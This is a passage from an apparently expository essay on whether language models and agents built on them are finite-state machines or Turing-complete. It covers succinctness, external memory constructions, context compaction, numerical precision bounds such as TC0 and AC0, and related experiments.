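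Simpler tasks show a similar gap on short inputs. Suppose a machine reads a list of ten-bit keys and must determine whether the last one appeared earlier. A finite-state machine has to track which of the 1,024 possible keys it has seen, and there are 2^1024 possible sets, again about 10^308. It needs a separate state for each set, because any two sets differ in at least one key, and the correct answer would differ if that key came next. Lists of up to about a thousand keys are enough to reach all of these states. A transformer with unique hard attention can collect the bits of each key in its early layers, find the earlier key that shares the most bits with the last one, and check whether all ten match. The set of keys fits in 128 bytes, so an enormous number of states doesn't imply a difficult task.

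The transformer's advantage is its shorter description. It still needs working memory for the whole list, because it keeps keys and values for every token. It also cannot recognise every regular language: with unique hard attention and no position vectors, no transformer of any size can compute parity, which a two-state machine can. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct transformers with ordinary averaging attention are, and whether training finds such compact solutions.

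A compact description can also be very hard to analyse. An algorithm can quickly determine whether a deterministic finite-state machine accepts any string. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the same question about their transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. This supports the view that the finite-state description is unhelpful. Each of these transformers has an equivalent finite-state machine, but in the worst case it is far too large to build.

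### Competence and performance

Linguists had a similar argument in the 1960s. English grammar allows a clause inside a clause, as in "the rat that the cat chased escaped", with no limit on the number of layers. But speakers lose track after two or three. Chomsky (1965) held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is "unaffected by such grammatically irrelevant conditions as memory limitations". He called this knowledge competence and distinguished it from performance, which is what people say and understand, and which also depends on memory, attention and mistakes.

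Olmsted (1967) objected to linguists who dismissed a limit of a million words per sentence as arbitrary. He pointed out that every sentence in every language anyone had studied was shorter than that. He was right about the facts, but adding the limit to a grammar would leave the old rules unchanged and add only a number, which would explain nothing about how sentences work. The same reply applies to the limit set by a current context window, which is close to a million words.

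The distinction between knowing a rule and having the memory to apply it is harder to support for language models. People can follow more deeply nested sentences with pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the rule and lack only the memory. To claim this of a model, one would have to show that the same weights still apply the rule when the text gets longer. A model that handles three layers may have learned either the general rule or three special cases, and its performance on short texts doesn't show which.

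### When the bound matters

The text in a full window of a million tokens amounts to about 2 megabytes. This is how much memory some exact tasks need if the input arrives piece by piece:

| Task | Working memory |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers, digit by digit from the right | 1 bit |
| Check parentheses nested up to a billion deep | 30 bits |
| Store a chess position | about 35 bytes |
| Record which of 8 million ID numbers have appeared | 1 megabyte |
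| Record which of a billion ID numbers have appeared | 125 megabytes |
| Store a human genome of 3.1 billion letters | about 775 megabytes |

The usable space is smaller than 2 megabytes because the input and the model's notes share the window, and the notes are rarely as compact as they could be. If a model tracks ID numbers by writing a one-token "yes" or "no" for each, a full window covers a million of them, which is equivalent to 125 kilobytes.

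How much memory a task needs also depends on the method. The usual way to list all primes up to 100 million is to mark off multiples in a table with one bit per number, which takes 12.5 megabytes. Dividing each number in turn by smaller ones takes a few dozen bytes but much more time. Many tasks that seem too large for the context window can similarly be done with less memory and more time.

A task can need very little memory and still take too long to finish. Trying every 128-bit encryption key requires little more than a 128-bit counter, but there are about 3 × 10^38 keys to try. With cryptography in mind, jbash argued that a useful definition of "can" has to take efficiency into account. By that standard, neither the number of states nor Turing-completeness is a good guide to what a computer can do in a practical amount of time.

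The bound does matter for an exact task that needs more memory than the context window provides, if no slower method would need less. One example is recording which of a billion ID numbers have appeared, in a single pass over the data. Someone with a small laptop could install more memory or keep the record on disk. A customer who uses a model through its developer's service cannot lengthen the window, so they have to store the record outside the model.

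## The view that memory outside the model decides its power

A Turing machine also has a finite-state part, its fixed table of rules, and all its extra power comes from the tape. People who hold the third view think of a language model as a finite controller like this one, so they focus on what storage the surrounding program provides. The same model could then be part of a finite-state system in one product and a Turing-complete system in another. Cui and colleagues even argue that context management affects a system's computational power more than the transformer does.

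### A language model with a dictionary

Schuurmans called language models finite automata at the start of his 2023 paper, and then showed how to get around this without changing any weights. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a dictionary, which is a store that keeps a value under each name. A short program runs this loop:

1. It looks up the entry "op", which contains the next prompt.
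2. Where the prompt refers to other entries, it inserts their values.
3. It sends the finished prompt to the model.
4. A parser searches the model's answer for new values to store and for numbers to raise or lower, and the program updates the dictionary.
5. It starts again, unless "op" now contains the word "halt".

The model plays the part of a processor here, and the dictionary plays the part of RAM.

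If the parser could carry out any computation, we could conclude nothing about the model from the result. Schuurmans therefore used only regular expressions, which are search patterns that a finite-state machine can match. He also limited the insertions in step 2 to at most two levels of nesting. If inserted text could contain further references, nested to any depth, the insertion step alone would go beyond what a finite-state machine can do.

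He then chose a universal Turing machine for the system to run. Such a machine can imitate any other Turing machine when its tape contains a suitable description of it, so a system that imitates one universal machine can compute everything that Turing machines can. His machine, published by Neary and Woods in 2009, has only 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then changes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1.

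Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. The dictionary stores every tape cell under its number and the position of the head under "i". If "i" is 42 and cell 42 contains a 1, the program looks up "i", then 42, and inserts the 1 into prompt A. The model should answer with instructions to write 1 at the current position, add one to "i" and use prompt A again. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the number 42, so the prompt stays the same length however far the head moves, and a fixed window is enough.

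This also makes a complete check possible. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 prompts, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans set the model to always produce its most probable token, ran all 29 prompts, and printed the answers, which were all correct. The rest of the proof is by induction, because if the dictionary matches the Turing machine's tape before a step and the model's answer is right, the two still match after it.

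The model could barely do the task. Schuurmans reports that other models failed and that he had to keep the prompts terse. He couldn't get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if, then, otherwise", so each prompt sets a default result and replaces it if the symbol is 1. A universal machine with six states and four symbols would have needed three conditions per state, and he found no clean way to make that work.

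### A queue instead of a dictionary

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, criticise the earlier design because its parsers "offload computational responsibility" from the model. Their own design has no dictionary or parser, and its only memory is one long string. At each step the program gives the model the first few symbols of the string, appends the model's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. The model therefore reaches new tokens only after everything ahead of them in the string, whereas in ordinary text generation they directly follow the text it has just processed.

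A model that always copies the first symbol only rotates the string. To compute something, it has to change symbols as they pass. With a window of two symbols, the output replaces the first symbol and can depend on the second. Each symbol can therefore change in response to its right-hand neighbour but not its left-hand one.

This makes it easy to move a Turing machine's head to the left. When the symbol just left of the head reaches the front of the queue, the head's marker is also in the window, so the model can copy the marker onto that symbol. Moving right is much harder, because the marker has to go almost all the way round the circle in the other direction, and the string has no record of how far it has gone. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with one marker that stays at the old position and two that travel, one fast and one slow, which they compare to the hands of a clock. When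 the slow marker arrives directly to the right of the stationary one, it is on the correct cell, and a final signal goes round the circle to fix the head there.

For a string of *n* symbols, a move to the left takes 2*n* steps and a move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. Each step is a call to the model, so with a thousand symbols a move to the left takes 2,000 calls and a move to the right takes about a billion.

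Each step deletes one symbol, so the string never gets longer if the model outputs only one symbol per step. Such a system can imitate any linear-space machine but not every Turing machine. To imitate any Turing machine, the model must output two symbols when the head reaches the end of the tape used so far. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules output two symbols. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing all the rules, followed by the two current symbols, and confirmed that it gave the right output for every rule.

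### Comparing two strings with three kinds of memory

Cui and colleagues study fixed systems with simple context managers. Besides its token queues, such a manager has only enough memory for one context window and a fixed amount of extra data. It can take tokens from the front of a queue, add tokens to the end and call the model, but it can't run general programs.

The string equality task from the first section shows how much the manager matters. Suppose each half has 1,000 binary symbols, with # between the halves.

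With a manager that summarises, the window holds everything the system has retained about the first half once it passes the #. If the window can hold only 500 bits, the system fails for the same reason as a finite-state machine with too few states. A better summary can't prevent this, and a larger window only raises the input length at which the system fails.

This holds for every such system because a Turing machine can imitate the system while reading the input once from left to right. The machine copies tokens onto a work tape until they fill one context window, computes the model's summary of them, and overwrites them with it. It needs only enough work tape to hold one window and simulate one pass of the model, and neither amount depends on the length of the input. Turing machines with a constant amount of work tape recognise only regular languages.

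Cui and colleagues also list checking a sum among the tasks this rules out. In their version, the numbers come one after another instead of in pairs of digits, so the system would have to store the whole first number while reading the second.

A manager with a queue keeps the whole string, so the model can check whether the halves on either side of the # match. With a start marker in front of the first half, the model passes a signal around the string, moving it one place left each time the whole string has gone through the window. The signal enters the second half from the right. When it reaches a symbol that is not yet crossed off, the model crosses that symbol off and uses the signal to carry it past the #. The model then compares it with the next symbol the signal reaches in the first half that is not crossed off. The model rejects if they differ. Otherwise, it crosses off the symbol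 in the first half too, and the signal continues past the start marker for another lap. The model accepts when the signal completes a lap with no symbols left to cross off in either half.

This works for halves of any length with a window of two tokens, but it is extremely slow. The string has 2,002 symbols, so a lap takes about four million steps, and a thousand laps take about four billion.

Cui and colleagues prove that queue systems of this kind, with one token per step, are exactly as powerful as linear-space machines. A Turing machine can simulate the queue using a tape as long as the input plus a fixed workspace for the model. Conversely, they use the result that a queue with a window of two can simulate any linear-space machine, and show that a transformer can carry out any rule table such a queue might need.

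Their transformer has a single layer with two parallel attention heads. If the window contains two different tokens, *a* and *b*, the first head mixes their vectors with weights of 0.73 for *a* and 0.27 for *b*, and the second head reverses the weights. These two mixtures are enough to recover both vectors exactly. The feed-forward network has one unit for each ordered pair of tokens, or 68,644 units for 262 tokens. Each unit is active only for its own pair, and the output layer then gives the token that the table prescribes for that pair.

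They also outline a way to make the queue grow while the model still produces one token per call. The manager calls the model twice on the same pair of tokens, each time with a different control token in front. It appends both outputs and deletes only one token, so the queue gets longer. When the queue should not grow, the model outputs an "empty" token, which the manager ignores.

With a dictionary like the one in Schuurmans's first paper, the comparison is easy to program. One entry stores a position in the first half, and another stores a position in the second half. Finding the # takes about a thousand calls. After that, each prompt contains the symbols at the two positions, and the model either advances both positions by one or rejects. The whole comparison takes about 2,000 calls.

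| What the program does with old text | Memory for an input of length *n* | What the system can recognise | Calls to compare halves of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises it | fixed | only regular languages | impossible once the halves hold more information than the window |
| Keeps it in a queue, one new token per step | proportional to *n* | what linear-space machines can | about 4 billion |
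| Keeps it in a queue, up to two new tokens per step | unlimited | what Turing machines can | at most about 4 billion |
| Reads and writes a dictionary | unlimited | what Turing machines can | about 2,000 |

For string equality, then, the dictionary only saves time, since a queue of fixed length can already do the task. Unlimited memory changes what can be computed in tasks such as recognising programs that halt, because nobody can calculate in advance how much memory such tasks will need.

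### An agent with a planner and a worker

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed-precision transformer is not Turing-complete, but agents built from such transformers are. Their design is closer to commercial agents than a queue of symbols is.

Qiao and colleagues' agent has a decision module and an execution module, both transformers, and a memory that holds one string. It also has a few tools that search the string, replace part of it, and check whether the work is finished. In each cycle, the decision module reads the memory and determines whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, a tool cuts out the relevant passage, the execution module rewrites it, and another tool puts the new version back. They compare the two modules to the planner and the workers in real agent systems.

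To imitate a Turing machine, the agent writes the machine's state into the tape, just before the cell under the head. If the tape is 0110, the head is on the third cell and the machine is in state 5, which is 101 in binary, the memory reads

01[101]10

Suppose the machine's rule is to replace the 1 with a 0, move right and change to state 2. The search tool extracts 1[101]1, the execution module turns it into 10[010], and the replacement tool produces

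010[010]0

The execution module handles only a short passage like this. If the Turing machine takes T steps, the agent makes at most T + 1 decisions, and its memory grows no faster than the running time plus the length of the input. Numerical precision depends on the machine's number of states, not the length of its input. A single transformer can also do both jobs if a prompt indicates which one to do.

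Unlike a deployed agent, however, the decision module in this theorem has no fixed context window, because it takes in the entire memory in every cycle and the memory has no maximum length. The module has little to look for in the memory, since the proof uses it to check for the halting state, and a search tool could presumably do that instead. But the theorem as stated assumes a transformer that accepts strings of any length, which is one of the assumptions that Cui and colleagues object to in earlier proofs.

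### Who does the computing

An obvious objection is that the machinery outside the model supplies the computational power. Cui and colleagues point out that if a context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. A theorem to that effect would hold even for a model with random weights, so it can't show much about language models.

The constructions deal with this by keeping the part outside the model weak. Schuurmans restricted his parser to finite-state operations, and the 2024 system has no parser. Cui and colleagues restrict their managers to simple operations on queues. Qiao and colleagues require tools that run in linear time and don't depend on which Turing machine the agent imitates. Both requirements would still allow a tool that carries out one step of a universal Turing machine, leaving the transformers with almost nothing to do.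 Their construction avoids this problem because the tools it uses only search, compare, delete and replace.

In all of these systems, the rules of the imitated machine are in the model's weights or prompt. The outside program moves symbols but doesn't choose them, which answers the objection on that narrow question.

But these results don't show that the system needs a language model. If someone wrote Schuurmans's 29 cases into the parser and removed Flan-U-PaLM, the system would still be Turing-complete, because a small finite table and unlimited memory are enough. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine when it works on a growing queue. Such a model needs only a table to predict each word from the previous three, and engineers were building similar ones decades before transformers.

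So the objection is right that these proofs are weak evidence of the model's ability, since a system can be Turing-complete even when its model is nearly useless. But the objection doesn't refute the third view, which holds that the memory makes the difference. If anything, the 4-gram result is good evidence for that view. It is also evidence against inferring from a model's finite number of states that a product built on it must be limited in the same way.

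### Compaction, memory files and code in current products

Several current products summarise old context, which developers often call compaction. Cui and colleagues cite the "/compact" command in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and "/compress" in Google's Gemini CLI, all three of which are command-line coding agents. These commands replace part of the earlier conversation with a shorter summary. A product that did nothing with old text except summarise it could recognise only regular languages.

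But these agents have other storage. A coding agent works in a directory of files, which remain after a compaction. It can compare two 10-megabyte files, which together would not fit into a million-token window, by reading a piece of each, noting how far it has got, and moving on. The note takes a few tokens, and the agent can safely lose everything else it has read.

Memory files go further, because the model can write to them as well as read them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memory as a Controlled Process* that agents increasingly rely on external memory to build up experience across tasks. Anthropic reports that file-based memory also helped Claude Fable 5 within a single task, a long card game. In Cui and colleagues' scheme, such files correspond to Schuurmans's dictionary, and so to a Turing machine.

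The match isn't perfect, because a model that refers to files by name has to fit the name into its window and so can only tell finitely many files apart. Processors with 16-bit addresses had the same problem. Schuurmans avoided it by keeping the cell numbers out of the prompts. But there are about as many possible names as possible windows, so nobody will run out of names.

Code execution makes the question of power easy to answer, as the Python example shows. Either GPT-6 Astra's command shell or its code interpreter would let a system do everything an ordinary computer can do. Products combine compaction, files and code, and one strong component is enough to put the whole system outside the finite-state class.

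Disks are finite too, so an agent with a disk is still a finite-state machine, as a laptop is. The third view therefore needs Akhlaghpour's argument that what matters is whether the memory can grow while the rules stay the same. Agents with files meet this criterion better than models do, because their owner can add a second disk without changing the model.

Code matters more than files for a task like recording which of a billion ID numbers have appeared. The record easily fits on a disk, but updating it with one model call per number, at one call per second, would take more than 30 years. A ten-line program does it in minutes. The interpreter then does all of the computing in the sense of the objection above, and the model contributes by writing the correct program. None of the theorems in this section measures how well a model writes such programs.

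### Choosing what to keep and finding it again

A Turing machine's rules determine exactly what it writes, and its head is always at the cell it reads next. A model with a large disk has to select what to store, and later it has to recognize when it needs stored information and work out where to find it.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Neural Paging*, treat this as an old problem in operating system design. A computer keeps the data it is using in fast memory and everything else on disk, and its operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between the two. Chen and Liu regard the context window as the fast memory. They propose a second, smaller network, the page controller, to decide which blocks of text to keep in the window, remove, or fetch in advance, so that the language model doesn't have to spend tokens on these decisions. They use the term page fault for when the model needs a block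 that is not in the window.

Chen and Liu restate the theorem that a model with growing external memory can imitate any Turing machine, and they note that it assumes the program can fetch a block by its exact address. Many agents instead search their notes by similarity of meaning, which Chen and Liu describe as a different kind of retrieval. If such a search finds the right block 95% of the time, an agent that makes 5,000 requests will miss 250 times on average. A reader may not notice a few misses in a report, but one wrong block is enough to ruin the imitation of a Turing machine.

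Chen and Liu tested several standard policies on artificial sequences of 5,000 requests for 64 blocks. At any time, 16 of the blocks were in frequent use, and that group changed every 500 requests. The window had room for eight blocks. An ideal policy with access to all future requests had page faults on 12% of requests. Removing the block that had gone unused the longest gave 23%. Removing the block with the fewest uses overall gave 58%, because the window filled up with blocks that had been popular in earlier phases. All these policies had the same window and the same external memory, and all would count as equally powerful in the table above.

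Those figures come from a simulation without a language model, and Chen and Liu haven't yet tried their controller on a real agent. They note that real agents are harder to handle because the text in the window affects what the model requests next, so a bad choice can change all the later requests. They guess that this affects at most 5% of requests in multi-step mathematics and 20 to 50% in open-ended conversation.

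Some evidence from working models suggests that the choice of what to keep matters a great deal. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu et al. (2026) built models that manage their own context. These reached up to 52% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research tasks, while standard models scored around 5%. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoMem* that when agents repeatedly summarise their history, this takes substantial computation, because the model has to generate every summary token by token.

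The comparison with operating systems is also imperfect because a language model has no mechanism for detecting missing data and waiting for it. When a processor needs a page that is not in fast memory, the hardware detects this, and the program waits until the page arrives. But if a decision from last week has dropped out of a language model's window and the summary doesn't mention it, the model produces its next token anyway, even though the decision may still be in a file on disk.

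## What fixed numerical precision takes from a transformer

The finite-state view relies on a limited window and a limited number of bits, and the argument so far has depended mostly on the window. Akhlaghpour considers the bits a technicality, since anyone who needs more precision can run the same computation with more. But other theorists have proved that rounding changes which tasks a transformer can do at all. These positions are easiest to compare on a single pass over an input that fits in the window, because no text has been lost and the model has written no notes.

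### How a sum gets stuck

Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits of each number. It can store 256 (100000000 in binary) because the trailing zeros aren't significant, but 257 (100000001) needs nine digits and has to be rounded. The nearest available numbers are 256 and 258, and under the standard rule for ties, 257 rounds to 256. A program that counts tokens in bfloat16 by repeatedly adding 1 therefore never gets past 256. Ordinary 32-bit floating point keeps 24 significant digits, so the same count stops at 2^24, or 16,777,216.

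The order of the additions matters too. If a program adds 1,024 ones in pairs, then adds those results in pairs, and so on, every intermediate result is a power of two, and bfloat16 gives exactly 1,024.

A transformer can count by averaging. When all the scores in an attention layer are equal, each of *n* tokens gets a weight of 1/*n*. For large enough *n*, this is less than half the smallest positive number that the format can store, so it rounds to zero. Every weight is then zero, and the layer's output no longer depends on the text. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) estimates that a text can reach about 2,048 tokens before this happens in an 8-bit floating-point format, 67 million in float16, and 2^134 (about 2 × 10^40) in bfloat16, which uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent than float16 does.

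A bfloat16 model with a million-token window will not round all its attention weights to zero, but it can lose detail. Suppose each of a million tokens has a value of 1 for yes or 0 for no, and an attention layer stores the average in bfloat16. The nearest bfloat16 numbers to 0.5 are about 0.498 and 0.504, so any count from 499,024 to 501,953 yes tokens gives a stored average of exactly 0.5. A yes lead of almost 4,000 tokens can therefore be stored as a tie.

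Encoding yes as +1 and no as −1 avoids the problem, because a tie then averages to 0 and a lead of two votes averages to 0.000002. Floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero, so bfloat16 stores that average with an error of less than half a percent. But the model has to learn such an encoding in training, and the program has to compute the average accurately before rounding it.

### Where real systems use more bits

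Engineers limit these problems by using extra bits for long sums. The matrix units in graphics processors typically multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer but add the products in 32 bits. Programmers also usually compute vector normalisation and the exponentials and sums in the attention formula in 32 bits, then round the results to 16 bits to store them for the next step.

FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes attention without the weight 1/*n*. It keeps one running sum of the exponentials and another of the exponentials times the values, both in 32-bit floating point, and divides the second by the first at the end. It subtracts the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, so when the scores are equal, each token adds exactly 1 to the first sum. A million tokens bring that sum to a million, far below 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes a 32-bit sum.

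A model's storage format is therefore a poor guide to how precisely it computes. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stores most of its keys and values in 4.5 bits per number, which makes individual scores less accurate but doesn't limit the sums over those scores to 4.5 bits. Even 32-bit arithmetic has fixed precision, though, so theorems about fixed precision apply to all these systems once the input is long enough.

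### Bounds when precision grows

Many theorists let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. Twenty bits can number a million positions, and 30 can number a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, under this assumption, a single pass stays within TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates.

Their proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. A number with *c* log₂ *n* bits has only *n*^*c* possible values, so any function of it fits in a table with *n*^*c* rows, and a circuit of depth three can look up the answer. For 20-bit numbers the table has about a million rows. This takes care of everything except the sums over all positions in attention, which majority gates can compute in constant depth. If the adding circuit has depth *a*, a transformer with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth

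3 + (9 + 2*a*)*L*

The length of the text does not appear in this formula.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* uses a tighter version of the bound to show that, for any such transformer, simple rules can convert any input into two whole numbers such that a single bit of their quotient gives the transformer's yes-or-no answer. Long division is therefore among the hardest problems that a single pass can solve.

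If certain widely believed conjectures hold, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that this limit applies to large enough inputs and that a transformer may solve small cases easily.

More bits would not take a single pass beyond TC0. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to levels of precision that he describes as going "far beyond what is practical". Akhlaghpour's advice to add bits when a computation needs them is still sound for a count that gets stuck at 256.

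### Bounds when precision is fixed

With a fixed number of bits, the class shrinks to AC0, which has no majority gates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for a model that rounds after every addition. In such a model, a sum of ones eventually stops increasing. In the bfloat16 example it stops at 256, so a total of 256 means there were at least 256 ones but doesn't show how many more. AC0 circuits can test whether at least *k* inputs are ones when *k* is fixed, but not whether more than half are.

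This bound is nearly exact in one sense. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that fixed-precision transformers can do everything in AC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the input length. That result describes a family of models whose vectors grow with the input, though, while a deployed model's vectors have a fixed length. They also explain that theorists often prefer logarithmic precision because, with a constant number of bits, a model can't spread its attention evenly over ever longer texts, and differences between types of transformer become harder to see.

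The timing of rounding can matter as much as the number of bits. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, assume that the model computes each average exactly and rounds only the result. They prove that every language such a model recognises is definable in a logic that can count the positions with some property, compare these counts, and test whether a position is, say, even or odd. This logic can define majority, which is outside AC0, but it can't define the strings in which all the 0s precede all the 1s, because it can't express that one position comes before another.

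If a model averages exactly and rounds only the final result to a whole number, it can detect a majority among any number of tokens. A share of 0.4999999 becomes 0, and a share of 0.5000001 becomes 1. Rounding after every addition would destroy this information before the average was complete. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite this paper among the sources for the AC0 bound, but a logic that includes majority cannot establish that bound by itself.

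Li and Cotterell (2025) found in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that one kind of fixed-precision transformer recognises exactly the languages that a simple temporal logic can define. The logic has "and", "not", tests such as "this is an a", and one temporal operator, "at some earlier position". It can require that a string contain a b with an a somewhere before it, but not that the a come immediately before the b.

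Vanishing weights can break even the operator "at some earlier position". If the format allows nonzero weights on at most 2,048 positions, a layer that spreads its attention over all earlier a's outputs zero once there are more than 2,048 of them, as if there were none. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The first layer marks each a at which it can still detect an earlier a. The second layer attends only to these marked a's, and its weights never vanish because there are at most 2,048 of them. If either layer detects an a, there was an earlier a.

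They also show that this logic corresponds to finite-state machines that never return to a state after leaving it. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an a changes state once, at the first a, and stays there. A machine for the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on alternates between two states, so it is not of this kind.

The four bounds rest on different assumptions:

| Source | Precision | Attention | Positions a token can attend to | Position information | Result |
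|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* | logarithmic | any scoring function | all | any that logarithmic precision can represent and compute | within TC0 |
| Li and colleagues | fixed, rounds every addition | softmax | itself and earlier ones | a learned vector for each position | within AC0 |
| Chiang and colleagues | fixed, rounds exact averages | softmax | all | sine waves that repeat | within a counting logic |
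| Li and Cotterell | fixed | softmax | earlier ones only | none | exactly the logic of "at some earlier position" |

Softmax is the ordinary weighting formula from the first section. Commercial models are most like the second row, although many compute position information from a formula instead of learning a vector for each position.

### Weaker than a machine with two states

Parity is in none of the three fixed-precision classes. It is not in AC0. The counting logic can compare the number of 1s with other counts, but it can't test whether that number is even. The two-state parity machine returns to its Even state after every second 1, which Li and Cotterell's machines are not allowed to do. So a fixed-precision transformer cannot compute parity in a single pass for inputs of every length, although a finite-state machine can do so with only two states.

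The transformer that David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed by hand in 2022 recognises parity, but its precision is not fixed. It uses each token's position divided by the length of the text, such as 3/1,000, and telling these fractions apart takes more bits as the text grows.

Calling Li and Cotterell's model "finite-state" therefore overstates what it can do. It recognises only regular languages, and it cannot recognise many simple ones. With arbitrary position vectors, however, a transformer could recognise some languages that no finite-state machine can. For example, a table of vectors marking positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would let it recognise strings whose length is a perfect square. It still could not recognise parity, which a finite-state machine can, so neither kind of machine is stronger than the other.

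A fixed-precision model has finitely many states, as the finite-state view holds. But a single pass runs the text through a fixed number of layers rather than updating a state at every symbol, and with fixed precision each sum in those layers can retain only a limited amount of information about the text.

Li and Cotterell tested their predictions on small transformers with five layers and no position vectors. They trained each model on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500, using five random seeds and three learning rates. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same tasks. These are the best accuracies from any run:

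| Task | In the logic? | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string begin with b? | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Does it contain an a with a b somewhere after it? | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Does it end with b? | no | 64.8% | 100% |
| Does it consist of repetitions of ab? | no | 87.7% | 100% |
| Is the number of b's even? | no | 52.1% | 100% |
| Is it a run of a's followed by equally many b's? | no | 83.3% | 100% |

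The transformers reached 100% on all five tasks expressible in the logic and on none of the seven others. Rounding did not cause these failures. The models computed in 32 bits, which was precise enough to count every b in a string of 500 symbols, and Li and Cotterell confirm that attention could cover every test string without any weight rounding to zero. The depth of the network and the solutions that training tends to find are more likely explanations.

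Some of the failures also come from the stripped-down design. A transformer with position vectors can look up the last symbol of a string, and one that can distinguish odd positions from even ones can check for repetitions of ab. Parity is a better test of the theory because position vectors don't remove the obstacle to computing it.

### Experiments that change the number of bits

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang et al., 2024) compares transformers with fixed and logarithmic precision. It proves that fixed-precision transformers of constant depth can add two numbers with vectors of reasonable length. To add a long list of numbers or multiply two long ones, they would need vectors that grow faster than any power of the input length, because both tasks can be used to compute majority. For example, adding a list of ones and zeros counts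 the ones. With logarithmic precision, vectors of constant length are enough to add lists, and vectors that grow with the square of the number of digits are enough to multiply.

They then trained small transformers with three or five layers from scratch, in bfloat16 and in 32-bit floating point. They trained each model on 51.2 million examples and tested it on 50,000 problems, counting only exact answers as correct. Models in both formats were over 94% accurate at adding two numbers of up to 32 digits. When adding three binary numbers, the 32-bit models stayed nearly perfect up to 11 digits, but the bfloat16 models' accuracy fell steeply between 7 and 10 digits. In binary multiplication, the bfloat16 models' accuracy dropped sharply at 13 digits. In decimal multiplication, it deteriorated at three digits with three layers and at four digits with five.

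These results show that precision can matter even for very short inputs, but they are weaker evidence for the theorems than Feng and colleagues suggest. The theorem about adding lists applies only as the list grows. Adding three numbers takes two ordinary additions, which AC0 circuits can do, so the theorem doesn't predict the failure in bfloat16. The multiplication results fit their theorem better, but a theorem about inputs beyond some unknown length can't explain a collapse at three digits.

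Feng and colleagues also treat 32-bit floating point as logarithmic precision, arguing that 32 is on the scale of the logarithm of 100,000 tokens. By that reasoning, the 16-bit format bfloat16 would qualify too, since log₂ 100,000 is about 17 and their problems were only a few dozen tokens long.

A model could also fail in bfloat16 because training didn't reach weights that would have worked in that format. The two formats were used in training as well as testing, and rounding can interfere with learning. For instance, a bfloat16 weight of 1 doesn't change if the update is smaller than about 0.002, unless the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weight.

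Their second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They compared the original in bfloat16 with a version whose weights they had compressed to four bits, testing both on 1,000 problems per task. Compression reduced accuracy on every task, and by nearly 20% on longer sums of three numbers. Even after further training on 60,000 arithmetic examples, the four-bit model was in some cases no better than the original without that training.

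This is useful for choosing a format, but it tests something different. The compression method, AWQ, stores weights in four bits and normally converts them back to 16 bits for the computation. This makes each weight slightly wrong but doesn't reduce the precision of the sums. The theorems concern the sums and other intermediate results, so a model with four-bit weights and 32-bit sums could make more arithmetic mistakes without being any closer to the AC0 limit.

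### What would show that rounding matters at today's lengths

A good experiment would take one trained model and change only the number of bits used for the sums inside attention. The task should depend on every token, such as determining which of two symbols is more common when the counts are nearly equal, and the model should have to answer in one pass. If the program adds one token at a time, a sum of ones gets stuck at 256 in bfloat16, at 2,048 in float16 and at 16,777,216 in 32 bits. Each extra significant binary digit doubles the limit. If rounding causes the failure, each extra digit should also double the length at which the model starts to fail.

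If the model fails at the same length in all three formats, something other than numerical precision is causing the failure, as in Li and Cotterell's 32-bit runs. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on models trained with the less precise sums, because training might produce an encoding that still works after rounding, like the +1 and −1 votes above.

A 32-bit count of the tokens in a million-token window stays well below the point where adding one no longer changes the total. Rounding is more likely to do damage between layers, where many systems store results in 16 bits or fewer, so the experiment should vary the storage format there separately.

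## Recurrent networks and state-space models with fixed memory

A recurrent network retains only a fixed-size hidden state, so the finite-state view applies to it more directly than to a transformer. Yet the best-known theorem about recurrent networks is that they are Turing-complete.

### A stack in the digits of one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network of 1,058 very simple units can simulate a universal Turing machine. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the other units' outputs, then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The network stores the tape as two numbers, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right. Each part works as a stack, because the machine only adds or removes the symbol nearest the head.

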